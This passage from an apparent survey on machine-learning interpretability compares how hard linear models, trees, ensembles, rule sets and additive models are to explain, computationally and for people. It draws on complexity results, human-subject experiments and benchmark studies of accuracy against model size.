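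The first two questions are easy to answer for linear models because a program can rank the features by their contribution to the score. Suppose a model adds 3 points for x₁, 2 each for x₂ and x₃, and 1 for x₄, and outputs yes at 4 points or more. An input with all four features scores 8. To flip the answer with the fewest changes, the program removes the largest contributions first. Removing x₁ lowers the score to 5, and also removing x₂ lowers it to 3, so two changes are enough. To find the smallest sufficient reason, the program keeps the features with the largest contributions and assumes the others are absent. Keeping only x₁ guarantees just 3 points, but keeping x₁ and x₂ guarantees at least 5, which is enough for a yes.

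For a tree, the fewest changes are also easy to find. The program goes through every leaf with the opposite answer, counts how many tests on its path the input fails, and picks the leaf with the lowest count. The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find because a feature may matter only in combination with others. The program therefore can't rank features separately and may have to try many sets of them. With 100 features there are about 17 trillion sets of ten. Checking any one set is quick, so the problem stays in NP. For a neural network even the check is hard, because networks can represent any logical formula, and this puts the search in the higher class Σ₂ᵖ.

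Most of these questions are therefore easier to answer for trees and linear models than for neural networks, but neither trees nor linear models are easier on all of them. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models, while counting the inputs that get a "yes" is easier for trees. For a tree, a program can add up the number of inputs that reach each "yes" leaf. For a linear model, it has to count the combinations of coefficients that reach the threshold, and there may be no fast way to do this if the coefficients have many digits.

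With small whole-number coefficients, however, the program can keep a table of how many combinations produce each total, and the count takes polynomial time. So the small points of a scoring system make it easier for computers to analyse as well as for people to add up. Even with long coefficients, a program can efficiently approximate the count for a linear model, but under standard assumptions it can't do so for neural networks.

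The ordinary complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues showed that networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than those with 36 on the minimum-change question. This result depends on a further assumption and applies to networks whose parameters have limited precision.

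### Single predictions and whole models

The questions so far are local, meaning each concerns the output for one input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) added global versions in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the output for every possible input. Finding the smallest such set amounts to finding which features can ever affect a decision.

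For linear models, the global task is harder than the local one, because it is coNP-complete while the local task takes polynomial time. Suppose three features are worth 10 points each, a fourth is worth 1 point, and the pass mark is 15. Without the fourth feature the total is 0, 10, 20 or 30, and one extra point never raises a failing total to 15, so the fourth feature never changes a decision even though its coefficient is nonzero. With many features and coefficients with many digits, it can be very hard to tell whether some combination comes close enough to the pass mark for a small coefficient to matter, which is why the proof uses subset-sum.

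Trees and neural networks show the opposite pattern. For trees, finding the smallest global reason takes polynomial time, while finding the smallest local reason is NP-complete. For neural networks, the global task is coNP-complete and the local task is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In the worst case, a single input has on the order of 2ⁿ/√n irreducible sufficient reasons, and the program has to find the smallest. Bassan and colleagues proved that a model has only one irreducible global reason, so the program can find it by dropping unnecessary features in any order. In a tree, it can check each step by comparing pairs of leaves. A tree with 1,024 leaves has 523,776 such pairs.

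These results don't contradict Räz's view that a linear model behaves the same way everywhere while a tree has to be learned region by region. Räz is concerned with how the score responds to each feature, which the coefficients show directly, whereas Bassan and colleagues ask whether a feature can ever push the score over a threshold. Answering their global question also falls far short of understanding the whole model. For the lender's large tree, the answer might be that all 30 features matter sometimes, which would not help the loan officer work out whom the tree accepts.

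### Which kinds of size matter

A model can be large because it has many parts or because each part is large, and these affect how hard the model is to explain in different ways. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, varied the number and size of the models in an ensemble. Ensembles of many trees remained hard to explain even when every tree was below a fixed size.

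Limiting the number of trees did help. A program can merge several trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. If each of k trees has m leaves, the merged tree has up to mᵏ leaves. For a fixed k, this is polynomial in the size of the trees, and most questions that are easy for one tree become easy for the ensemble. Finding the smallest sufficient reason stays hard because it is already hard for a single tree.

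Even the "easy" case can be hard in practice. Three trees with 8 leaves each merge into one tree with up to 512 leaves, but merging ten such trees can produce more than a billion leaves, and merging 100 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better for computing explanations than many shallow ones.

Ensembles of as few as two linear models are hard to explain. Suppose one model outputs yes when a weighted sum is at least some target, and the other when it is at most that target. Both output yes only if the sum equals the target, so deciding whether the ensemble can ever output yes is the subset-sum problem. With two linear models, the minimum-change question and checking a sufficient reason are both hard, and with five, the complexity of finding the smallest sufficient reason rises to Σ₂ᵖ. Two formulas that a person could read separately can thus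 be hard to analyse together when the ensemble combines their votes, although adding their scores instead would give another linear formula.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes trees, rule sets, rule lists and their ensembles more broadly. The table shows when the computing time needed to explain a single prediction grows polynomially. "Few" and "small" mean below some fixed limit.

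| Model | Irreducible sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason | Fewest changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Always | Few leaves for one of the two outcomes, or a small reason | Always |
| Rule set or rule list | Few rules | Few rules | Few rules, or few changes |
| Tree ensemble | Few trees | Few trees, each with few leaves for one outcome | Few trees, or few changes |

A large tree can meet the condition for smallest sufficient reasons if only a few of its leaves give one of the two answers. If the lender's tree had hundreds of leaves that grant a loan but only five that refuse one, the relevant number would be five. Limiting the size of the reason also helps, since 100 features form only 161,700 sets of three, but the work rises steeply as the limit increases.

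Rule sets and rule lists are harder to explain than trees, even though their if-then form looks simpler. A program can inspect a tree's paths separately because they never overlap, but the rules in a set can overlap in complicated ways, and it may be hard to tell whether they cover every input. Even finding an irreducible sufficient reason is hard when the number of rules is unlimited, and keeping each rule short doesn't change this.

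Short rules do help with the minimum-change question when the number of changes is also small. A program can pick a rule with the opposite outcome and change the input to satisfy it. If an earlier rule still applies, the program changes a feature so that one of that rule's conditions fails. If each rule has at most *a* conditions and the program may change at most *k* features, the time grows as *aᵏ* times the square of the list's total size. With three conditions and four changes, *aᵏ* is only 81.

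The guarantee for models with few rules is much less practical. It depends on a measure of the model's structure, which Ordyniak and colleagues prove is at most 3 × 2³ʳ for a model with r rules. For a list of 30 rules, that bound exceeds 10²⁷. The theorem shows that the difficulty comes from the number of rules, but not that a program based on the proof could handle 30 of them.

How hard a GAM is to explain depends more on the shape of its curves and the values its features can take than on the number of curves. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, showed that smallest sufficient reasons and minimum changes take polynomial time to find if every feature has a fixed, short list of possible values. If features can take any value in a range, both tasks remain easy for smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces but become hard when a neural network computes each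 curve. To find a sufficient reason, a program needs the highest and lowest points of each curve, and a deep network can produce a curve with so many peaks that a chart drawn at normal resolution might not show them all.

### Why a linear model with 10,000 features counts as easy

Barceló and colleagues judge how easy a model is to explain by how much work a computer must do to produce the explanation. A program can rank 10,000 contributions in well under a second, so a linear model of that size is still easy to explain by their standard. But no person could take in 10,000 coefficients, or anything close to that many, because human memory is too limited.

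The complexity classes measure the time needed to find an explanation, and an explanation that is quick to find can still be too long to use. Suppose a model gives one point for each of 10,000 features, the pass mark is 5,000, and an applicant has all of them. The smallest sufficient reason contains 5,000 features, and reversing the decision takes 5,001 changes. A computer finds both answers immediately, but the applicant could do nothing with either.

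Complexity classes describe how the required computation grows with size across all models of a type, so they can't show when a particular model becomes too large for a person to understand. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees in general, but a person can find one by hand for the lender's four-leaf tree.

Most of the results are also worst-case results. To prove that a task is hard, researchers construct special models that encode a known hard problem, and the trees that lenders train may be much easier to analyse. Barceló and colleagues accept this limitation and don't claim that their definition is right for human understanding. They also acknowledge that the ranking of models depends on which questions one asks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* likewise distinguishes computational interpretability from human understanding, which is the more common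 concern.

The results support large transparent models most strongly when a person needs to understand one prediction and the explanation is short. If a few of the 10,000 features account for most of the weight, a program could tell a refused applicant which two changes would get the loan approved, and the applicant could check the arithmetic without reading the other 9,998 coefficients. An auditor who wants to know what kinds of people the model refuses would still need another way to summarise the model.

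## Experiments on how well people follow small and large models

Researchers test how well people can follow a model by giving them the model and a task. The simplest task is simulation, in which people work out what the model will predict for a particular case. Other tasks test whether people rely on a model's prediction when it is right, notice when it is badly wrong, and can tell how changing one input would affect the output. A model that helps people with one task may not help with another.

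### Two features or eight, visible or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and published their hypotheses before each experiment. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. For each apartment they saw eight features: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

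The smaller version of the model used only bathrooms and floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the formula gives $1,015,000. The larger version kept the formula's three numbers and added a term for each of the other six features, which gives $957,560 for the same apartment. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, so both versions showed $1.0 million. With one exception, the researchers chose test apartments whose rounded predictions matched. People in different groups therefore got the same advice, and any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

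In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group used the two-feature version and another used the eight-feature version, both with the coefficients shown. Two more groups used the same versions with the coefficients hidden, and the fifth group had no model. After practising on ten apartments, each participant with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

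People who saw the two-feature formula guessed its predictions most accurately, as the researchers had expected. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with people who saw none. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, which weakens it as evidence, but the gap was wide and appeared again in the second experiment.

The arithmetic may explain part of the gap. With two features, a participant does two multiplications, one of them by 1,000, and subtracts a constant. With eight features, the participant has to work out eight products and add them. Participants who weren't shown the coefficients had to rely on the practice examples and their general sense of prices, which apparently worked better than attempting the long sum.

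The eight-feature formula also had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The lender's formula with two overlapping income figures had the same problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the negative coefficient may have confused people or looked like a mistake. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of adding terms with the effect of an odd coefficient.

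A pilot for a later experiment suggests that people can learn a very small formula well enough to use it from memory. Participants made a first estimate of each new apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the formula's prices of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

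### Following good advice

On apartments with ordinary layouts, participants would on average have made more accurate estimates by copying the model. The researchers expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference. They had chosen the number of participants to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect.

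People who saw the two-feature formula said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. The confidence gap was not significant in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten to match typical American ones, but the other main results were the same. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula made the least accurate price estimates of the four groups with a model, though this comparison was also unplanned.

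The third experiment measured the influence of the model in a different way. A thousand new participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there would be a model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers calculated the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. This measure separates people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the model. The researchers again found no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Telling people that the hidden model's predictions came from a human expert also made no significant difference.

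These results are evidence against the idea that people will make better use of a model simply because it is small and visible. People with any version of the model still priced ordinary apartments better than people without one, so the results aren't evidence against small models in general.

### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test had unusual layouts. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and 750 square feet, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature formula gives $1,190,000, which is 83 per cent too high. The eight-feature version gives about $1,100,000, which makes this apartment the exception to the matching. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both versions of the model predict a price of about $1.5 million for it. The predictions are too high because the model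 adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are.

Participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's excessive $1.5 million estimate than participants who didn't, even though the visible formula should have helped them see where the extra money came from. The second experiment gave the same result. For the less extreme two-bathroom apartment, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, but people who saw the coefficients gave estimates further from the true price.

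Participants without a model priced the two-bathroom apartment more accurately than any group with one. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimates towards it.

In the third experiment, where people priced each apartment before seeing the model, showing the coefficients made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's errors. One of the two reasons Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed for the change is information overload. A screen full of coefficients may keep people from noticing that an apartment is strange, but people who have already priced it without the coefficients have had a chance to notice.

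The other reason is that participants anchored on their own guesses. In the first two experiments, they gave their final estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those with the two-feature formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, so they were looking at a high number. Those without coefficients tended to assume, wrongly, that the prediction would reflect the odd layout, so they guessed too low a prediction, and that low number helped them arrive at a more sensible price.

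If this account is right, being good at simulating the model made people worse at correcting it, even though the two abilities are often treated as parts of the same understanding. The participants who predicted the model best were also more inclined to accept its mistake.

### Testing information overload

The fourth experiment tested whether overload was the cause. Its 800 participants all used the two-feature model, with or without visible coefficients, and no longer had to guess its predictions. They priced two invented apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms. One was the apartment from the earlier experiments, and the other had only 350 square feet, for which the model still predicts $1,140,000. Half the participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account.

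As before, among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the excessive predictions. This experiment had no guessing step, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. The message led people to depart further from the model's predictions, and among those who got it, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference for either apartment.

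The result fits the overload account but doesn't establish it. The message described exactly what people needed to notice, so it could have helped them whatever the reason they had missed it. Before the first experiment, the researchers had also raised the possibility that people may follow a model more when they understand how it makes its predictions. A formula with a price for each bathroom explains the high total, and someone who accepts the explanation may stop looking for problems. A warning about the layout would weaken that effect too.

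A large formula also can't have caused overload in this experiment, because the formula had only two coefficients and a constant, and Cowan estimates that working memory holds about four chunks. Participants did, however, also see the apartment's eight feature values. The experiment supports the view that showing a formula can distract people from the case they are judging, but it gives no evidence that longer formulas distract them more. In the first experiment, the number of features had no significant effect on how well people corrected the $1.5 million prediction.

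The researchers could easily see from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments around that flaw. They had plenty of time, statistical training and a reason to look for errors, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. An auditor checking the lender's formula is in a similar position to the researchers, while a loan officer working through a queue of applications is more like the participants. A visible formula could therefore help the auditor but not the officer, and might even make the officer less alert.

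Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers could ask users for their own estimate first, warn them automatically about unusual cases, and hide the coefficients until someone asks for them. They present these as ideas for future tests.

### Which kinds of length slow people down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several aspects of rule sets separately to test which ones make a larger model harder to follow. Comparing two versions of one formula can't separate these effects. They invented stories about aliens so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In a medical version, the rules linked an alien's symptoms to suitable classes of drugs. In a recipe version, they linked settings such as the weekend to the foods the alien liked.

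The participants did three tasks with these rules. In simulation, they gave a recommendation that followed from the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether a recommendation would stop or start being correct if one symptom or setting changed. Participants could do all three tasks by reading the rules on the screen, without memorising them.

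The researchers varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule's output, the number of new concepts, and the number of times the relevant inputs appeared. A new concept was a combination of inputs that recurred in the rules. In the lender's rules, for example, "overstretched" could stand for a debt share above 40 per cent and an income below 60,000. The table gives the estimated extra time per unit, and that time multiplied by the range tested.

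| What increased | Range tested | Extra seconds per unit (medical, recipe) | Extra seconds over the whole range (medical, recipe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 2 to 10 | 1.2, 1.0 | 9, 8 |
| Terms in each output | 2 to 5 | 2.4, 1.6 | 7, 5 |
| New concepts | 1 to 5 | 6.0, 5.9 | 24, 24 |
| Appearances of relevant inputs | 2 to 5 | 1.9, 0.9 | 6, 3 |

Each new concept added about as much time as five or six extra rules. Repeated inputs had no statistically significant effect in either version. The effects of more rules and longer outputs stayed significant after a strict correction for the number of tests in only one version. Lage and colleagues write that this was the recipe version, but the p-values in their table point to the medical one.

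The result for repeated inputs contrasts with findings from complexity theory, where overlap between rules is a main reason rule sets are hard for computers to explain. Designers of rule sets often try to reduce overlap, which also reduces repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest that, to help human readers, designers should pay more attention to the length of the rule set and to how they introduce new concepts.

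Correct answers took longer when the rules defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name than when they spelled the concept out each time. The difference was about 8 seconds in the recipe version and 13 seconds in the medical one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because names make each rule shorter. They suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer working through one long line to working through two short ones.

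The participants had only just met these concepts, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the benefits of chunking. A credit officer who has used "overstretched" for years might well be faster with the name. Lage and colleagues propose testing whether familiarity changes the result.

None of the four changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they measured time only for correct answers, so participants probably took longer with a longer model instead of making more mistakes. This might not hold for people in a hurry, because participants under time pressure in the pilot studies preferred to guess.

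The type of question mattered more than the length of the rule set. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took about 14 seconds longer than simulation questions in the recipe version and 21 seconds longer in the medical one. Both differences are larger than the time added by going from two rules to ten. The odds of a correct answer were also more than three-quarters lower for counterfactual questions. A refused borrower who asks what would have happened with one fewer missed payment is asking a counterfactual question, so a rule set that an officer can apply easily may still be hard to use for answering borrowers.

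The researchers recruited 900 people but kept only 367 in their analysis. They removed six for taking more than five minutes over a question, and most of the rest for failing the practice questions. Everyone who stayed had answered all three questions correctly in at least one of two practice rounds. The times in the table therefore describe people who could already handle simple logic. Many of the people removed had trouble following if-then rules at all.

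### When more detail helps

Lage and colleagues cite work by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), Elomaa, and Kulesza and colleagues (2013) in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable. Kulesza and colleagues varied how complete and how accurate a recommendation system's explanations were, and found that completeness helped people understand how the system worked.

These findings are consistent with the slower times for longer rule sets, because the researchers measured different things. Someone who only has to apply the rules gains nothing from extra ones, but an explanation that leaves out half of what a recommendation system takes into account may mislead someone who wants to know how the system behaves in general. A short explanation of a large system is quick to read but incomplete, while a small model can be explained briefly without leaving anything out.

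People may also find a longer explanation more convincing without understanding more. Lage and colleagues describe research by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) on systems that advise doctors. Very detailed explanations increased trust, and would have looked best if the researchers had measured only that, but they also led people to rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this but reduced trust.

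The same could happen with a single rule. An officer may see "refuse if the debt share is above 40 per cent" as arbitrary, and prefer a rule that also requires a low income and a recent missed payment, because it seems to describe a bad risk more fully. But each added condition only narrows the group of applicants the rule covers, and doesn't show whether the rule predicts well. Asking people which rule they prefer is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they can use it.

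### Predicting algorithms without seeing inside them

In the experiments so far, at least some participants could read the model. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested how well people can predict an algorithm from its behaviour alone. They argue that an algorithm's computational complexity is not what makes it hard to predict. According to their theory, people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

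- The idea behind it comes easily to mind, which they call availability.
- People can grasp that idea as a single concept, which they call compactness.
- The algorithm applies the concept as the person would, which they call alignment.

The researchers tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from X (formerly Twitter). Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, with posts it ranked very high at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom. The researchers told participants nothing about how the algorithm worked. Participants then practised on pairs of new posts, predicting which one the algorithm would rank higher and learning whether they were right. Finally, they did the same task without feedback.

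Five of the algorithms met all three conditions. Two were simple, with one putting the most-liked posts first and the other the most recent. The other three used complex models. One ranked posts by how toxic a content-moderation system judged them, and two used the language model GPT-4o to rate how factual or how well written each post was. The remaining twenty failed at least one condition. One counted first-person pronouns, an easy computation that few people would think of. Another subtracted twenty times the retweets from the likes and divided the result by the views, a combination of familiar numbers with no obvious meaning. A third ranked posts by likes but added random noise.

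Participants predicted correctly in 85 per cent of cases for the five algorithms that met all the conditions and in 54 per cent for the other twenty. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The lowest figure among the five was 79.6 per cent, and the highest among the twenty was 61.6 per cent. People were much better at predicting a large language model's judgement of writing quality than at predicting a simple count of pronouns or commas.

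This is strong evidence that an algorithm with few parts can be hard to predict and one with billions of parameters can be easy. It is weaker evidence about transparent models, because participants never saw how any of the algorithms worked. Anyone told that a feed ranks posts by their number of first-person pronouns could predict the order by counting them. Popowski and colleagues accept that such algorithms are compact and aligned once people realise what they do. Their participants had trouble discovering the rule, which a transparent model would have shown them.

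Requiring alignment also comes close to assuming the result. If a person and an algorithm apply the same concept in the same way, their answers agree by definition, and if the researchers add random noise to an algorithm, nobody can predict it perfectly. The more informative finding is that people failed to predict the pronoun count, even though it had no noise and followed its rule exactly, because they were looking for something else.

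The participants' descriptions support this interpretation. Only 133 of the 1,250 people described a rule that matched the real one closely or completely, and 125 of them had one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions. People whose description matched completely rarely had trouble applying the rule and predicted correctly in 97.5 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for those whose description was entirely wrong.

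### Correct predictions from wrong ideas

Some participants predicted the algorithm's rankings well despite misunderstanding its rule. People who thought that the feed ranked posts by replies, retweets or views could predict the algorithm that ranked by likes, because all four gave the same order for every pair the researchers compared. The ranking by writing quality agreed with a ranking by low toxicity in 85 per cent of pairs. One participant put shorter posts first and was right 87 per cent of the time, although the algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Overall, 8 per cent of participants scored at least 80 per cent with little or no idea of the real rule.

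A person who uses a familiar concept to predict what a model will do will be right about typical cases but may be surprised by unusual ones, where the usual correlations don't hold and errors are most likely to matter. The apartment model had a similar weakness. It could price ordinary apartments well without using the number of bedrooms, because apartments with more bathrooms usually have more bedrooms, but it failed on the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

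The test favoured typical cases. The researchers drew each pair from posts that the algorithm had ranked very high and very low, so the two usually differed greatly. A lender's version of the test would ask an officer to compare a well-paid applicant with no debts and a poorly paid one who has missed several payments. Most people could predict the outcome without knowing anything about the model. Disputes are more likely to come from applicants near the pass mark, and an accuracy of 85 per cent on clear cases is weak evidence of how well people would predict the model's decisions about those applicants.

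Popowski and colleagues also distinguish between predicting what an algorithm will do and detecting its errors, and they say that detecting errors often requires understanding its internals. A moderator who expects a toxicity filter to remove toxic posts will predict its decisions correctly most of the time. To find out why it removed a harmless post, the moderator would need to know which words or patterns triggered the removal.

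Yet the apartment experiments show that seeing a model's internals doesn't guarantee that people will detect its errors either. Participants who weren't shown the coefficients understood the formula less well but were better at correcting the worst prediction, apparently because they expected the model to behave sensibly and trusted that expectation over the price it gave. For someone whose job is to correct individual predictions, knowledge of the subject and attention to the case may matter more than access to the model.

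In Popowski and colleagues' theory, a model with many features can still be compact if people already see the features as one thing, as when they group likes, views and retweets under "engagement". They say that one variable is clearly compact and a hundred unrelated ones are not, but they see no obvious number at which an algorithm becomes too complicated. When participants made up their own explanations, 652 used a single feature, 339 used two and 130 used three. People who added features often did so after a simpler idea had failed, and usually didn't say how the features fitted together.

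### Curves and heatmaps

A GAM with interactions poses a similar problem for readers, who have to combine several charts to find the effect of one feature. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes replacing the two-feature surfaces with several curves for the same feature. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. A reader needs only the curve that fits the case.

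The researchers tested this with 25 people, 13 of whom described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning. The participants answered two multiple-choice questions about how the hour affects the predicted number of rentals, once with conditional curves and once with an ordinary curve and heatmaps, which use colour to show the effect of two features together. They answered correctly 54 per cent of the time with the conditional curves and 34 per cent with the heatmaps. Most of the difference came from a question about how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals, which 40 per cent answered correctly with the conditional curves and 12 per cent with the heatmaps.

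The sample was so small that these percentages represent ten correct answers to that question against three. The order of the tasks also makes the comparison less certain. Everyone used the conditional curves first and had already practised with them on an invented model, while the heatmaps appeared only with the bicycle data. Practice may have helped people with the curves, and tiredness may have hurt them with the heatmaps, though having already seen the bicycle data could have helped them there. The researchers acknowledge that they balanced neither the order nor the difficulty of the data.

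The experts did no better with heatmaps than the other participants, although heatmaps are standard in their field. This is consistent with Räz's view that surfaces are harder to interpret than curves. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the researchers compared two kinds of chart and didn't vary how many curves people had to read. They state that people can answer the questions at a glance with two curves but not with eight, but they didn't test this with participants.

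### The range of sizes tested

All the visible models in these experiments were small compared with the enlarged versions of the lender's models.

| Model | Sizes that people could read | Participants analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula for apartment prices | 2 or 8 features | About 3,800 online workers |
| Rule sets about aliens | 2, 5 or 10 rules in the test of length | 367 online workers |
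| Feed-ranking algorithms | None, because the rules were hidden | 1,250 online workers |
| GAMs of bicycle rentals | One version of each kind of chart | 25 people, about half with advanced knowledge |

These experiments didn't test whether people could follow a linear formula with 100 features, a list of 30 rules or a tree with 1,024 leaves. People would probably find such models harder to follow, given what happened between two and eight features. But the experiments can't show how much harder, or whether understanding declines gradually or drops sharply at some point.

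Two sizes are too few to locate a threshold. The results for the apartment formula are compatible with a limit of four features, which would match research on working memory, but they fit a limit of three, five or seven equally well. The rule sets came in three lengths, and the researchers fitted a straight line, which assumes that each extra rule adds the same amount of time. If each rule after the tenth adds much more time, their analysis would not reveal it. To find a threshold, researchers would have to test many sizes of the same type of model, and they would probably find a different limit for each task.

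The participants' inexperience also limits the results. Most were lay people who had never seen the model before and used it for only one session. The rule-set experiments took about 19 minutes on average, and the feed experiment about 20. A loan officer may use the same scoring system every day for years, and could learn an eight-feature formula as well as the apartment participants knew the two-feature one. Long use could also make the officer less watchful, and a 20-minute session can't show either effect.

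The apartment experiments also left out the usual reason for making a model larger, which is to improve its predictions. The researchers gave the two versions nearly identical accuracy to isolate the effect of presentation, so participants with the eight-feature formula had six more terms to read but got no better predictions. A lender who adds six features normally expects to catch more bad loans, and whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how many more.

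## How much accuracy small models give up in benchmark comparisons

To measure the accuracy lost by choosing a small model, researchers train several kinds of model on the same datasets and test them on held-out cases. Some transparent models do about as well as black boxes in these comparisons, but those models are seldom small.

### The supposed trade-off and Rudin's reply

The common view is that readable models predict less accurately because a model with few parts can represent fewer patterns. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) say that logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability, is often too simple to capture complex patterns, which may make it less accurate than more flexible models.

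Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for income and missed payments. She writes that on such data, neural networks and tree ensembles often do no significantly better than logistic regression or rule lists if the analyst has prepared the data well. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

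Rudin criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and isn't based on data. She also asks whether it is fair to compare a 1984 tree-building method with a 2018 deep-learning model and blame the difference on interpretability.

Rudin also argues that readable models help analysts improve their data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how they arose. The most accurate models the team found were sparse ones, with features built during this process. A benchmark with a fixed dataset can't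 measure this benefit. But an analyst could also use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result, which might recover the last 1 per cent.

*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy as contentious. One side holds that simpler models lose accuracy, and the other that this seldom happens in practice. Rudin claims that the trade-off is often absent, which single examples can neither prove nor disprove.

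### Sixteen transparent methods on 216 datasets

In January 2026, Billa and colleagues published what they believe is the most extensive comparison of transparent methods so far. They took their datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection, and left out artificial ones. They used 137 datasets for regression, which means predicting a number, and 79 for classification into two groups. They tested twelve methods in total, five only on regression, three only on classification, and four on both.

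For each dataset, the researchers trained on half of the cases, used a quarter to choose each method's settings, and tested on the remaining quarter. They repeated this four times with different splits. They limited the settings to keep the models fairly small. For example, trees could have a depth of at most 6, which allows up to 64 leaves.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM from Microsoft Research, was the most accurate method overall. An EBM learns its curves by adding up many small trees that each use one feature. It can also include terms for pairs of features, and Billa and colleagues allowed up to two such terms.

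They scored regression by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a very crude prediction, the average outcome for everyone:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average scores 0. By this measure the methods fell into three groups.

| Rank in regression | Methods |
|---|---|
| First | EBM |
| Second | Symbolic regression, GAM with curves from neural networks, linear regression with added powers and products of features |
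| Third | Decision trees, nearest neighbours, three kinds of plain linear model |

The plain linear models had the lowest scores overall. They fell behind mainly on datasets where the outcome doesn't follow a straight line. Decision trees did poorly when the relation was close to linear, because a tree of depth 6 can only approximate a slope with at most 64 flat steps, while a linear model needs one coefficient. When a single feature was closely related to the outcome, all the methods did about equally well.

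For classification, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a lender's model flags 100 applicants as likely to default. Of the 120 applicants who do default, 60 were flagged. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who default, 60/100, and recall is the share of defaulters the model flagged, 60/120. The F1 score is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, or about 0.55.

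On this measure the EBM had a slight advantage and a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes did badly, but the other models' scores overlapped too much to give a stable order. Logistic regression, standard trees and very sparse trees each won on some datasets. This might be partly because a classifier can get the details of a curve wrong without putting anyone on the wrong side of the threshold. That can't be the full explanation, though, because the order was still unclear when the researchers scored the predicted probabilities instead.

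### What extra terms and nodes add

Comparing methods within one family gives a more direct estimate of how a model's size affects its accuracy. Billa and colleagues compared ordinary linear regression with lasso, a version that drops many terms by setting their coefficients to zero. Lasso produced much shorter formulas with no significant loss of accuracy.

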